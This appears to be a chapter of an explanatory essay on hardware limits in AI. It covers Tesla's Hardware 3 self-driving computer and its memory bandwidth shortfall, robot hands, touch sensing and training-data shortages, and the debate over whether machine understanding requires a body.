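In 2019 Tesla replaced its 2016 computer with Hardware 3, which used a chip that Tesla designed and processed about 20 times as many images a second. Owners with the older computer who had bought the self-driving package got the new one free. Tesla then made the same promise about Hardware 3. It sold the package for up to $15,000 and installed the computer in about 4 million cars before Hardware 4, also called AI4, began to replace it in 2023.

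Quartz describes how Tesla gave up the second promise. In January 2025 Musk admitted that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of customers who had bought the package. But in October 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "we have not completely given up on HW3". On an earnings call in April 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", meaning Full Self-Driving without a person watching the road.

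Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability; Plans Hardware Upgrades and "Micro-Factories"* reports that Musk called memory bandwidth "the choke point" and said Hardware 3 had only an eighth as much as Hardware 4. The cameras would also need replacing, so the promise had failed for the sensors as well as the computer. He proposed doing the upgrades in small factories in big cities because service centres would be too slow. In the meantime, Hardware 3 cars would get a smaller, "distilled" version of the current software.

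By the next earnings call, in July, the plan had become vaguer. Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* reports that Musk thought it would "make sense" to upgrade the cars at some point, probably with a later computer. One candidate would not reach production until mid-2027, and another, AI5, would go into Tesla's humanoid robot first. In October, shareholders ranked a question about upgrades fifth on the list for the next call. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla answered lower-ranked questions but never mentioned this one.

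### Why memory bandwidth became the limit

*Memory bandwidth* is the amount of data a processor can fetch from its main memory each second. It differs from memory size, which was King's concern in translation, and from calculation speed, which was Moravec's. A processor that can multiply trillions of numbers a second still has to wait if memory supplies them more slowly than that.

The image-recognition networks of 2016 needed little memory bandwidth. A convolutional network reuses its filters across the image, so the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it thousands of times. Each Hardware 3 chip also has 64 megabytes of very fast memory next to its multipliers. A network as large as AlexNet, with 60 million parameters at one byte each, would just fit there, so the chip would rarely have to fetch parameters from main memory.

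In Tesla's early software, neural networks identified lanes and cars, and programmers wrote the rules for responding to them. Around 2021 Tesla began using transformers to combine the images from each car's eight cameras into a single view of the surroundings. Version 12, released widely in 2024, replaced most of the hand-written driving rules with a network that learned from videos of people driving. Musk said in 2025 that the next major network would have about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. Networks with billions of parameters do not fit in the chip's 64 megabytes, so the chip has to fetch most of the parameters again for every decision, along with stored information about the last few seconds of video that the transformer's attention may need.

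Tesla does not publish the size of its networks, so this example assumes a network with 5 billion parameters of one byte each, all of which the chip must read once per decision. The table gives the time this takes on one chip and how far a car moves in that time at 100 km/h. The last row is Electrek's estimate of what Hardware 3 achieves in practice.

| Computer | Gigabytes per second | Time to read the network | Distance travelled |
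|---|---|---|---|
| AI4 | 224 | 0.02 seconds | 0.6 m |
| Hardware 3, as announced | 68 | 0.07 seconds | 2 m |
| Hardware 3, as estimated | 28 | 0.18 seconds | 5 m |

If Hardware 3 ran the same network as AI4, it would make the same decisions, but later, and a car has to react before it reaches an obstacle. Tesla can make the network smaller, as it did for the distilled version, or run it less often, but either change is likely to make the driving worse.

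### A fault in the chip

In April 2026 Musk said that Hardware 3 had an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, but Tesla's published figures gave it about a third. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that he explained the difference to shareholders on 3 December 2026. The chip's network controller, which came from another company's design, has a fault that cuts the effective bandwidth from the planned third to an eighth. He announced no replacement computers. Owners who bought the self-driving package can transfer it to a new Tesla and will get a discount, but he did not say how much.

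Tesla had previously blamed the shortfall on underestimating how much computing power driving would need, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). The new explanation, that the HW3 hardware is defective, may matter in court because, as WinFuture notes, the law may treat a defect differently from a miscalculation. The courts have not decided whether the original promise was false. In October 2026 an American appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla owners, but only because there was no proof that all of them had seen the statement about hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

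The fault explains at most part of the shortage. A perfect Hardware 3 chip would have had a bandwidth of 68 gigabytes per second, still less than a third of AI4's, and customers' cars with AI4 do not yet drive without supervision either. Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the problem. Engineers may have known early on, in which case the company kept selling a promise it had reason to doubt. If they found out late, the networks of the first few years were probably too small for the missing bandwidth to be noticeable.

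### A specification without a program

Tesla could not have calculated the right bandwidth in 2016, whether or not the controller was faulty. The hardware a task needs depends on the algorithm used, and nobody had an algorithm that could drive a car unsupervised wherever its owner wanted to go. Tesla began designing the Hardware 3 chip early that year, more than a year before the transformer appeared. The chip's designers gave it many multipliers and a small amount of very fast memory, which made sense for the networks they knew.

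King's specification for translation had the same weakness, though he claimed the hardware was inadequate. Both he and Tesla based their requirements on the methods of the day. Tesla's engineers had sixty more years of experience to draw on, but they too were specifying hardware for a problem nobody had solved. Google had an easier job with the TPU because the program it was meant to run already worked.

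Waymo avoided the problem by selling rides instead of cars with onboard computers. It owns its cars, so when the software needed better equipment, it could build a new generation and retire the old one at its own expense. Tesla's approach also had advantages, since millions of customers paid for the cars that collected its training videos.

A smaller network might eventually drive a Hardware 3 car unsupervised, and tests of current software cannot rule this out. But the oldest of these cars are already seven years old, and their owners bought unsupervised driving for those particular cars, not for Hardware 3 computers in general.

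The same test now applies to the newer computer, Hardware 4. Musk said in April that converting cars to it would let them drive unsupervised and join the robotaxi fleet. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in October that the robotaxis' software would reach customers with version 15, and that unsupervised driving would follow around the second quarter of 2027. Tesla has better grounds this time because its software already drives without supervision in part of Austin. But customers will want to use it on roads that the robotaxis have never had to cover, and driving well enough on those roads may again require a larger neural network than Tesla has now.

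## Robot hands, touch and the shortage of training data

Unlike self-driving cars, household robots have to handle things, so the dispute about what robots lack covers hands, motors and joints as well as sensors. In August 2025 Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, called it a misconception that hardware was the limit. According to a translation of his speech in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*, he thought existing hardware, "including dexterous hands", was good enough and the AI models controlling it were the weak point. A month later the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that humanoids would need a far better sense of touch than anyone had yet built.

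Both men have a commercial interest in their answers. Wang's company sells robot bodies, and Brooks's builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. Better evidence comes from robots that have done the same job first with a person in control and then alone.

### Housework by remote control

Around 2008 a Stanford University group under Kenneth Salisbury built PR1, a robot with two arms and a wheeled base. Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos of it cleaning up a room, unloading a dishwasher, feeding someone and bringing a beer. A person operated the robot in all of them, according to the Stanford Personal Robotics Program. Springs supported the weight of the arms, so each arm could lift about 12 pounds using motors weak enough to be safe. Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics* puts the prototype's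 cost at $50,000, which Salisbury expected to fall to $10,000–15,000 in mass production.

Instead, the price rose to $400,000 for PR1's successor, PR2. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2014) reported that at this price "there were no customers for pool playing or even beer fetching". PR2 could open doors by itself, but only those without a closing spring.

ALOHA, the two-armed system that Zhao and colleagues built for under $20,000, made the remote-control test much cheaper. The operator moves a pair of small arms by hand, and a larger pair copies them. The designers took 15 tasks from demonstration videos of a rival system that had two human-like hands and cost at least $400,000. Using simple two-fingered grippers, they did 14 of the tasks in a similar time. The exception was rotating two balls in the palm of one hand. The result is more convincing because they had not picked the tasks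 to suit their own robot.

*Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) put the arms on a wheeled base, bringing the total cost to $32,000. The operator is tied to the robot at the waist and moves the base by walking. People used the robot to cook a three-course meal, clean a public bathroom and do laundry. The table compares the robot's results on some tasks under human control with its success after training.

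| Robot | Task | Time with a person in control | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR1 | Cleaning up a room | not given | not tested |
| ALOHA | Putting a battery into a remote control | 8–14 seconds | 96% |
| ALOHA | Threading a Velcro tie through its loop | 8–14 seconds | 20% |
| Mobile ALOHA | Wiping up spilled wine | 26 seconds | 95% |
| Mobile ALOHA | Putting a heavy pot into a cabinet | 30 seconds | 85% |
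| Mobile ALOHA | Frying and serving a shrimp | 75 seconds | 40% |

The shrimp figure comes from only five attempts. The times are for experts, but eight newcomers got close to them by their fifth try, cutting their average time from 46 seconds to 28 for the wine and from 75 to 36 for the cabinet.

ALOHA also has limits that no operator can overcome. Its motors are too weak to twist open a sealed bottle of water. It cannot open a drinks can, which takes something like a fingernail, or a child-proof pill bottle, which takes several fingers on each hand.

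### The same arms without the operator

For most tasks, Zhao and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations and trained a neural network to imitate the operator, using camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Earlier methods usually predicted one movement at a time, so small errors added up until the robot reached a position that no demonstration had covered, and it froze or fumbled. The new method predicted 100 movements at once, or about two seconds of action. It succeeded at the battery task in 96% of attempts and at opening a resealable bag in 88%. Four earlier methods never completed either task on the same robot.

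Only the algorithm changed, so this comparison is about as well controlled as robotics offers, and it supports Wang. Computing power was not the obstacle either. Training the 80-million-parameter network took about five hours on one gaming graphics card and used at most 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is half of what AlexNet needed in 2012, so the two cards that trained AlexNet could have trained this network in about three days with enough memory. But nobody in 2012 had the method, which uses a transformer.

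Fu and colleagues held the algorithm constant and changed the data. They trained the Mobile ALOHA robot on 50 demonstrations of calling and entering a lift, but it never succeeded, mostly because it missed the button. They then added 825 demonstrations of unrelated tasks, such as tearing a paper towel, which other people had recorded with robot arms fixed to a table. The success rate rose to 95%. The extra data made no difference on another task, which involved a cabinet, so adding demonstrations does not always help.

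Some tasks were physically possible for a robot but too hard for its control program to learn. Operators could unwrap a sweet using ALOHA. After training on 50 demonstrations, the robot picked up the sweet in all ten attempts and pulled on both ends in eight, but it never got the wrapper off. The seam can end up anywhere, and even the operators had to look for a break in the printed pattern to find it.

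### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks the largest shortage is data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and pictures used to train a large AI model. The largest set of robot data he knew of would take about one year to watch.

The first figure is easy to reproduce. If a language model learns from 15 trillion word-pieces, or about 11 trillion words, someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need 11 × 10¹² / 240 = 4.6 × 10¹⁰ minutes, or about 87,000 years, to read the same text. For the second figure, one example is a model that the American company Physical Intelligence trained in 2024 on some 10,000 hours, or 1.1 years, of robot data.

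Goldberg concluded that, at current rates, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had. He meant this as a warning against complacency rather than a forecast, since it assumes that people will keep collecting only one year of data per year. In an interview for The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that eight hours of remote control produce only eight hours of data. That limit applies to each robot, so companies can collect data faster by using many robots at once. According to eWeek's *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near ‘ChatGPT Moment'*, China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Operating all of them for 2,000 hours a year would produce about 9,000 years of data annually and close the gap in about eleven years, at an enormous cost in wages.

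Data collection has accelerated. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours (31 years) of people and robots handling objects. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total. Much depends on whether data from hand-held recording devices is as useful as data from robots.

The estimate's more basic weakness is that nobody knows how much data a robot needs. Goldberg expects a robot to need more than a language model because handling objects is harder than writing. But reading time is an odd measure of what a network can learn, and a robot can get much of its knowledge of objects and instructions from models already trained on web data.

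Goldberg also considered two cheaper sources. Simulated practice works well for walking and backflips, but gripping depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but programs cannot yet recover exact finger movements from flat images. He therefore proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work and letting them collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages, far more than the one year in his comparison, though it covers a single kind of job.

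Wang at first rejected this diagnosis, saying that the industry paid too much attention to data and too little to model design. Within weeks he accepted that both were obstacles, according to TMTPost's *AI Has the Power to Transform Robotics*. The ALOHA experiments support his revised view, since a better algorithm fixed the battery task and more data fixed the lift task.

### Numbed fingertips

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In 2025 Tesla and the American start-up Figure announced plans to train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip.

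He cites two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick a match out of the box, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles as she turns the match around. She eventually lights it, but takes about four times as long.

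No robot hand comes close to sensing as much as a human hand, which has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slide, which prompts a person to tighten their grip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and force.

The films show only one person doing one task. The woman had relied on her fingertips all her life and had no time to get used to the numbness. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. A robot that has never had a sense of touch might learn to depend on other signals, and many robots have a camera on each wrist with a close view of the fingers. The experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and more reliable, but the woman still completed the task with numb fingertips.

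Brooks also argues that networks learned to recognise speech and pictures only after engineers had put the raw signals into a suitable form, which they could do because people had spent a century recording and transmitting sound and images. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. If he is right, the missing sensor is also why the data is missing. He probably overstates how much preparation learning requires, since image networks introduced in 2020 do without most of the built-in structure he describes and work very well when they have enough pictures. But no large collection of recorded touch exists for a network to learn from.

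### What operators cannot feel

The remote-control test doesn't cover touch well. Operators usually feel very little through the robot, so they avoid tasks that depend on touch or do them slowly. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried the $20,000 humanoid NEO in October 2025, the robot took five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher, even with an employee of its maker, 1X, steering it. People also choose to film tasks that suit the robot, which was part of LaViers's objection to judging a robot's body by remote control.

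Surgeons provide the largest body of evidence on working without touch. In 2024 they performed about 2.7 million operations with da Vinci robots, nearly all with models that gave them no sense of force. They learn to judge how hard they are pulling by watching how the tissue stretches. So a skilled person can do delicate work by sight alone, at least with excellent instruments and a magnified view.

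They do better with touch, however. In 2023 Max Bergholz and colleagues pooled 56 papers that compared surgical robots with and without artificial force feedback. They measured each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. Feedback improved completion time by 0.83, success by 0.80 and accuracy by 1.50, and reduced average force on the tissue by 0.83. A difference of 0.83 means the average person with feedback was faster than about 80% of those without it. These are large effects, though much of the research uses practice tasks instead of patients.

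In *Flash ALOHA* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), operators put their fingers into handles on the robot's own grippers and guided the arms through the task, so they felt every contact. Seven people with little or no experience tried to insert a battery both this way and by moving a second pair of arms. They were up to three times as fast when they held the robot itself. They also sat closer to the work and could see it better, so the study does not isolate the effect of touch as *ViHaTeleop* did by keeping the robot hand the same.

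Robots trained on faster demonstrations worked faster. The table shows results for networks trained on each kind of demonstration, including success rates for the robot working alone.

| Task | Trained by remote control | Trained by hand guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Putting in a battery | 55%, 17.9 seconds | 85%, 5.7 seconds |
| Separating two stacked cups | 75%, 8.8 seconds | 90%, 4.0 seconds |
| Clearing four items of tableware | 90%, 16.1 seconds | 100%, 6.8 seconds |

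The learning method was largely the one Zhao and colleagues had introduced in 2023. The arms were different, which may account for part of the gain. Running the slower robot at double speed cut its success with the battery from 55% to 15%.

These robots worked at close to human speed without touch sensors. The people who trained them could feel what they were doing, and the networks learned to reproduce the resulting movements from camera images and joint positions. This counts against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, although no task in the table is as delicate as picking up a match. Yao and colleagues list the lack of touch sensing as a limitation and want to add touch sensors.

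They also found a task for which the remote-control test gives the wrong answer. Nobody on the team could use remote control to make one arm toss a ball and the other catch it. After hand-guided training, a robot did this on its own in under two seconds, with an 80% success rate. However, it needed special arms with fast, low-friction joints.

### Hands that wear out

A robot hand can work well enough for a demonstration and still be useless in a factory. Brooks notes that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry, which still mostly uses suction cups and grippers with two parallel fingers.

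Tesla has had trouble with the hands and forearms of its humanoid robot, Optimus. In 2025 *The Information* reported that the company had a stock of robot bodies without them. That October Elon Musk told investors that the hand and forearm made up most of the robot's engineering difficulty. Human fingers get much of their strength from muscles in the forearm, and a robot that copies this has to fit many small motors and cables into the same narrow space.

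Figure ran into a similar problem at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where its second humanoid loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours. The forearm failed most often, because motors, wiring and heat were crowded together in it. Figure removed the moving cables from the wrist of its next model. The software could already do the job, so better software would not have prevented these breakdowns.

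Wang also complained about failure-prone cables, only weeks after saying that hardware was sufficient. In Caixin Global's *High-Powered Chips Unusable in Humanoid Robots, Unitree CEO Says* (2025), he says a powerful graphics card such as Nvidia's 4090 would drain a robot's battery within minutes and produce too much heat and noise. The battery claim looks exaggerated. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, puts a typical humanoid's battery at 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, and the card uses up to 450 watts, so the smaller battery could run it for more than four hours if the robot stood still. Even a battery a fifth of that size would last nearly an hour. Heat is a better objection, since the robot would have to remove up to 450 watts of it from a closed body. In his August speech, Wang had put the practical limit for on-board computing at about 100 watts and suggested that robots could use a larger computer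 nearby.

VerWey's review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also cites financial analysts who found only a few humanoid robot parts that suppliers cannot yet mass-produce, including touch sensors, sensors for twisting forces, and a type of screw that turns a motor's rotation into a strong push. The analysts thus agree with Wang about most of the body and with Brooks about touch.

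VerWey gives a price range of $50,000 to $500,000 for a humanoid, but Unitree's small R1 started at 39,900 yuan, about $5,500. The basic R1 has no working fingers, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a robot that can do housework.

### Robots trained on many tasks

A *robot foundation model* is a single network trained on many tasks, and often on several kinds of robot, that people can adapt to new tasks. Most start from a model already trained on images and text from the web. The network receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plates in the sink", and produces movements for the robot.

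Google's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, learned mainly from thousands of hours of demonstrations on ALOHA 2 robots. *ALOHA 2* (2024) describes these as a sturdier version of the original arms. After further training on six long tasks, such as folding a paper fox, Gemini Robotics succeeded 79% of the time on average. It never failed at packing a lunch box, which takes more than two minutes. The grippers still had two fingers and no sense of touch, so the improvement came from the model and its data.

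Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model of April 2025 controlled a wheeled robot with two arms as it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company also trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of places, and found that more variety improved performance on the same robot. With data from about 100 places, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home.

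In November 2025 the company let a later model, π*0.6, practise and learn from its mistakes. This more than doubled the work it did per hour on some of the hardest tasks. It made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The robot again had ordinary grippers, and the gain came from a new training method.

The following month Physical Intelligence took up a challenge that Brooks had used in his essay, a list by his colleague Benjie Holson of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do and no humanoid could. Physical Intelligence trained its model on several of them, with less than nine hours of demonstrations for each. Its robots used a key, washed a greasy frying pan and went through a self-closing door of the kind that had defeated PR2. On average, they succeeded in about half of their attempts. A network trained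 on the same demonstrations but without earlier robot training completed none of the tasks, which is strong evidence that data from other tasks helps. Hardware was the obstacle in one challenge, hanging up a shirt with a sleeve turned inside out, because the gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve.

Generalist reported the highest success rates. Its April 2026 model, GEN-1, averaged 99% on a set of tasks where earlier models had reached 64%, and worked about three times as fast as the best previous systems. Each task needed only about an hour of data from the robot itself. The company attributes the results to its much larger collection of general training data, so this too is a result about models and data.

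Figure changed both its robot's hardware and the model that controls it. In 2025, with the same humanoid, it increased the training data for sorting packages from 10 hours to 60, and the time per package fell from 6.8 seconds to 4.3. In October, a few weeks after Brooks's essay criticised the company for relying on video, it introduced a robot with cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. In January 2026, this robot used the cameras and sensors to take single pills out of a box and to push a measured amount of liquid from a syringe. Figure said that its robots could not do these tasks before.

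None of this amounts to a general-purpose household robot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’* that Wang admitted in August 2026 that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task. Their movements could go wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres. He now expected the breakthrough in two to three years at best and five or even ten at worst, whereas a year earlier he had said one to three years, and five at most. He still blamed the models, but Brooks would also expect a hand that cannot feel to make errors in the last few millimetres.

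### Telling the two diagnoses apart

Neither diagnosis applies to robots in general, because the obstacle changes from task to task. The table lists observations that identify the obstacle, including some already made.

| Task | Observation | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Unwrapping a sweet | An operator can do it with the same arms, but the trained robot cannot | Model or data |
| Calling a lift | The same robot succeeds after training on more demonstrations | Data |
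| Tidying an unfamiliar home | The same robot improves as it trains in more places | Data |
| Opening a sealed bottle | The motors cannot produce enough force for any operator | Body |
| Turning a shirt sleeve | The gripper does not fit inside | Body |
| Tossing and catching a ball | Operators fail, but a hand-guided robot learns it | Remote controls |
| Working a full factory shift | Most stoppages are broken parts | Body |
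| Working a full factory shift | Most stoppages are wrong movements by a sound robot | Model or data |

It is still unclear whether a robot needs touch to light a match. One test would be to give skilled operators a robot hand with good touch sensors and switch the feedback on and off. If they succeed only when they can feel the match, sight is not enough for a person using that hand. A second test would be to train the same network on the same demonstrations, with and without the touch readings. If the network without touch catches up as the number of demonstrations grows, the problem was a shortage of data. If it levels off at a lower success rate while the other keeps improving, Brooks is right about that task.

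## Whether understanding requires a body

Brooks's argument about touch concerns jobs that people do with their hands. A much broader hardware claim is that a machine without senses and a body cannot understand anything, whatever program it runs. If that is true, neither faster processors nor better algorithms will enable such a machine to understand.

People have meant at least three things by the claim that understanding requires a body. Some think words mean nothing to a machine that has no contact with the things they refer to. Others think intelligence can develop only in something that moves and acts. The most modest version is that a machine needs senses because text contains too little data.

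### The dictionary problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad wanted to know how a machine's symbols could have meaning in themselves, not just the meaning people read into them.

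Harnad was criticizing AI built from symbols and rules, and he thought the problem had a solution. A neural network could learn to sort sensory input into categories, which would connect a basic set of words to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) quotes his view that a machine could compose the rest of the language from those words. So even he thought that many words need no direct contact with the things they name. In his example, someone who knows what horses and stripes look like can learn what a zebra is from a description.

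A machine might give all the right answers and mean nothing by them, so a claim about meaning alone implies nothing about behaviour. But in 1989 Harnad also suggested that a machine might need a robot's abilities to converse like a person. *Language Writ Large* (2024), his dialogue with GPT-4, calls human-level conversation T2, and conversation combined with human-level physical abilities T3. His suggestion implies that a machine may be unable to reach T2 without what it takes to reach T3.

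In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked judges to exchange messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then pick the person. When Llama 3.1 405B, which had learned only from text, was told to play a certain character, judges picked it as the person 56% of the time. Harnad had in mind a test that could last a lifetime, so five minutes cannot refute him, but a text-only model got further than one would expect from his suggestion. In *Language writ large* he suggests that constraints within human language, at a very large scale, may explain why these models do so well without senses.

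### Colour, space and touch from text alone

Ellie Pavlick proposes a more practical test in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*. If nobody can measure a difference between the concepts of a model with senses and those of a model without them, there is little reason to say the senses matter. Colour suits such tests because a text-only model has never seen any.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether colours that look alike have similar representations in three text-only models. They took the 18 most common names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples and placed them on a chart where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. For Google's BERT, the rank correlation reached 0.24 when the words appeared in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red" (1 would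 be perfect agreement and 0 none). After the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained.

In a second test, they fitted a simple formula that turned BERT's representations of colour words into positions on the chart. The share of the variation it explained was up to 0.76 higher than with shuffled colours. Counts of which words occur near each other did almost as well, at 0.70 to 0.72, so most of this information is present in ordinary patterns of word use. The models learned the broad groups, with violet near purple and far from olive, but did not reliably order the colours within a group.

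In 2022, Roma Patel and Pavlick gave text-only models a few examples of a small grid written out in characters, each with the correct word for a position, such as "left". The largest model, GPT-3, could then use some related words, such as "right", that the examples had not covered. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites this as evidence that a model can reason about navigation without having perceived anything. The result is also a small version of Harnad's own solution, since connecting a few words to a world was enough to connect some others.

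Text-only models learn real geography too. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 the names of tens of thousands of places. A simple formula could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the numbers inside the network, and the estimates explained about 90% of the variation in the true coordinates.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu et al., 2023) compared human and model ratings of 4,442 words. The ratings agreed most on qualities unrelated to the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. They agreed less on sensory qualities, such as how strongly people experience it by sight or smell, and least on movement, such as how much people use their hands or feet with it. A model that had also learned from pictures did better on visual qualities. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that a model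 combining vision and language matched people's judgements of how alike pictures are better than a model based on language alone. The two models did equally well at matching judgements of sentences.

Adding vision to a language model does not always help. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with versions that also process images. The text-only model matched human ratings of abstract concepts more closely at both sizes, scoring 0.70 against 0.52 for the larger and 0.51 against 0.46 for the smaller. The versions also differed in other parts of their training, so vision may not have caused the drop. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's ratings of other words. This closes part of the gap without giving the model sight or touch, but it relies on more reports from people who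 have those senses.

One objection to all these experiments is that people with bodies wrote the text. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) argues that language encodes bodily experience. This is surely true, and it explains how a language model can correctly answer whether a toy box fits inside a writing pen. But the objection replaces the claim that the machine needs a body with the claim that somebody does. A text-only model benefits from its writers' eyes and hands, much as a distilled model benefits from its teacher's training. An engineer deciding whether to build a robot needs to know only whether the machine itself must have eyes and hands.

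### Intelligence from the ground up

In his 1967 article "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people notice what matters in a situation because of their physical skills and needs, not by following rules. This was a good criticism of programs built from hand-written rules, which had no way to pick out the relevant facts. Dreyfus later extended the argument to neural networks, saying that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a humanlike body.

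In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) turned a similar idea into an engineering programme. He proposed that an intelligent system's representations must be "grounded in the physical world". Such a system would get all its knowledge from sensors and express all its goals as physical actions, so "typed input and output are no longer of interest".

Brooks argued that AI needed a body but not a powerful processor. His group built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, that wandered about, avoided obstacles and followed moving things. Each car's program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. Squirt, a 50-gram robot with a 1,300-byte program, hid in dark corners and crept towards places where it had recently detected a noise.

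Brooks supported the hypothesis with the history of life. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and humans about 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Sensing and moving therefore took up nearly all of evolutionary time, and Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be "rather simple" once a creature can do both. He considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and engineers could start there. He replied that robots controlled by symbols performed worse than his own, though a comparison of robots is hardly evidence about reasoning.

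Brooks wrote that his hypothesis should be judged by evidence, and the evidence has contradicted it. He was right that sensing and moving are the harder part. Robots still fumble the last few millimetres of a grasp, while AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But that AI worked through typed input and output, and it reached advanced mathematics without first learning to walk. Robots haven't developed in the order he proposed either, since most robot foundation models train on text and pictures from the web before they learn to move.

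Oren Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for studying intelligence. He suggested letting programs act inside operating systems and databases, which are real environments but much cheaper to experiment in. Today's AI agents work in such environments.

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 also count against the need for a body. The test consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The models improved this much without bodies.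 But the games are much more orderly than a real kitchen, so the results are better evidence for Etzioni's point about interaction than for success in the physical world.

### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun's argument is about data. In 2024 he compared the text used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen in 16,000 waking hours. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* gives his figures, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports those he used in 2026.

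| Year | Text | Child's vision | Child's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10¹³ word-pieces × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | about 58 times |
| 2026 | about 10¹⁴ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes | none |

*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) explains that the 20 million bytes a second come from two optic nerves with a million fibres each, at ten bytes a second per fibre. The 2026 total fits a rate of one byte a second per fibre. That is probably more accurate, since Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends about 10 million bits, or 1.25 million bytes, a second. The child's advantage has disappeared because the estimate for vision fell about tenfold and the estimate for text rose fivefold.

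Counting bytes is also a poor way to compare the two. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, while a sentence can sum up years of someone's observation. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because it lets a system learn by predicting what comes next. But children born blind receive almost none of these bytes and still learn to talk and reason. Because they have touch, hearing and a body, their case is evidence against this calculation, but not against the broader claim that understanding requires a body.

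Unlike Brooks, LeCun does not think intelligence requires a body. He told Fridman that it needs grounding in "some reality", which could be a simulation. If his argument is right, a machine with enough video and a suitable way of learning from it will acquire a child's physical common sense.

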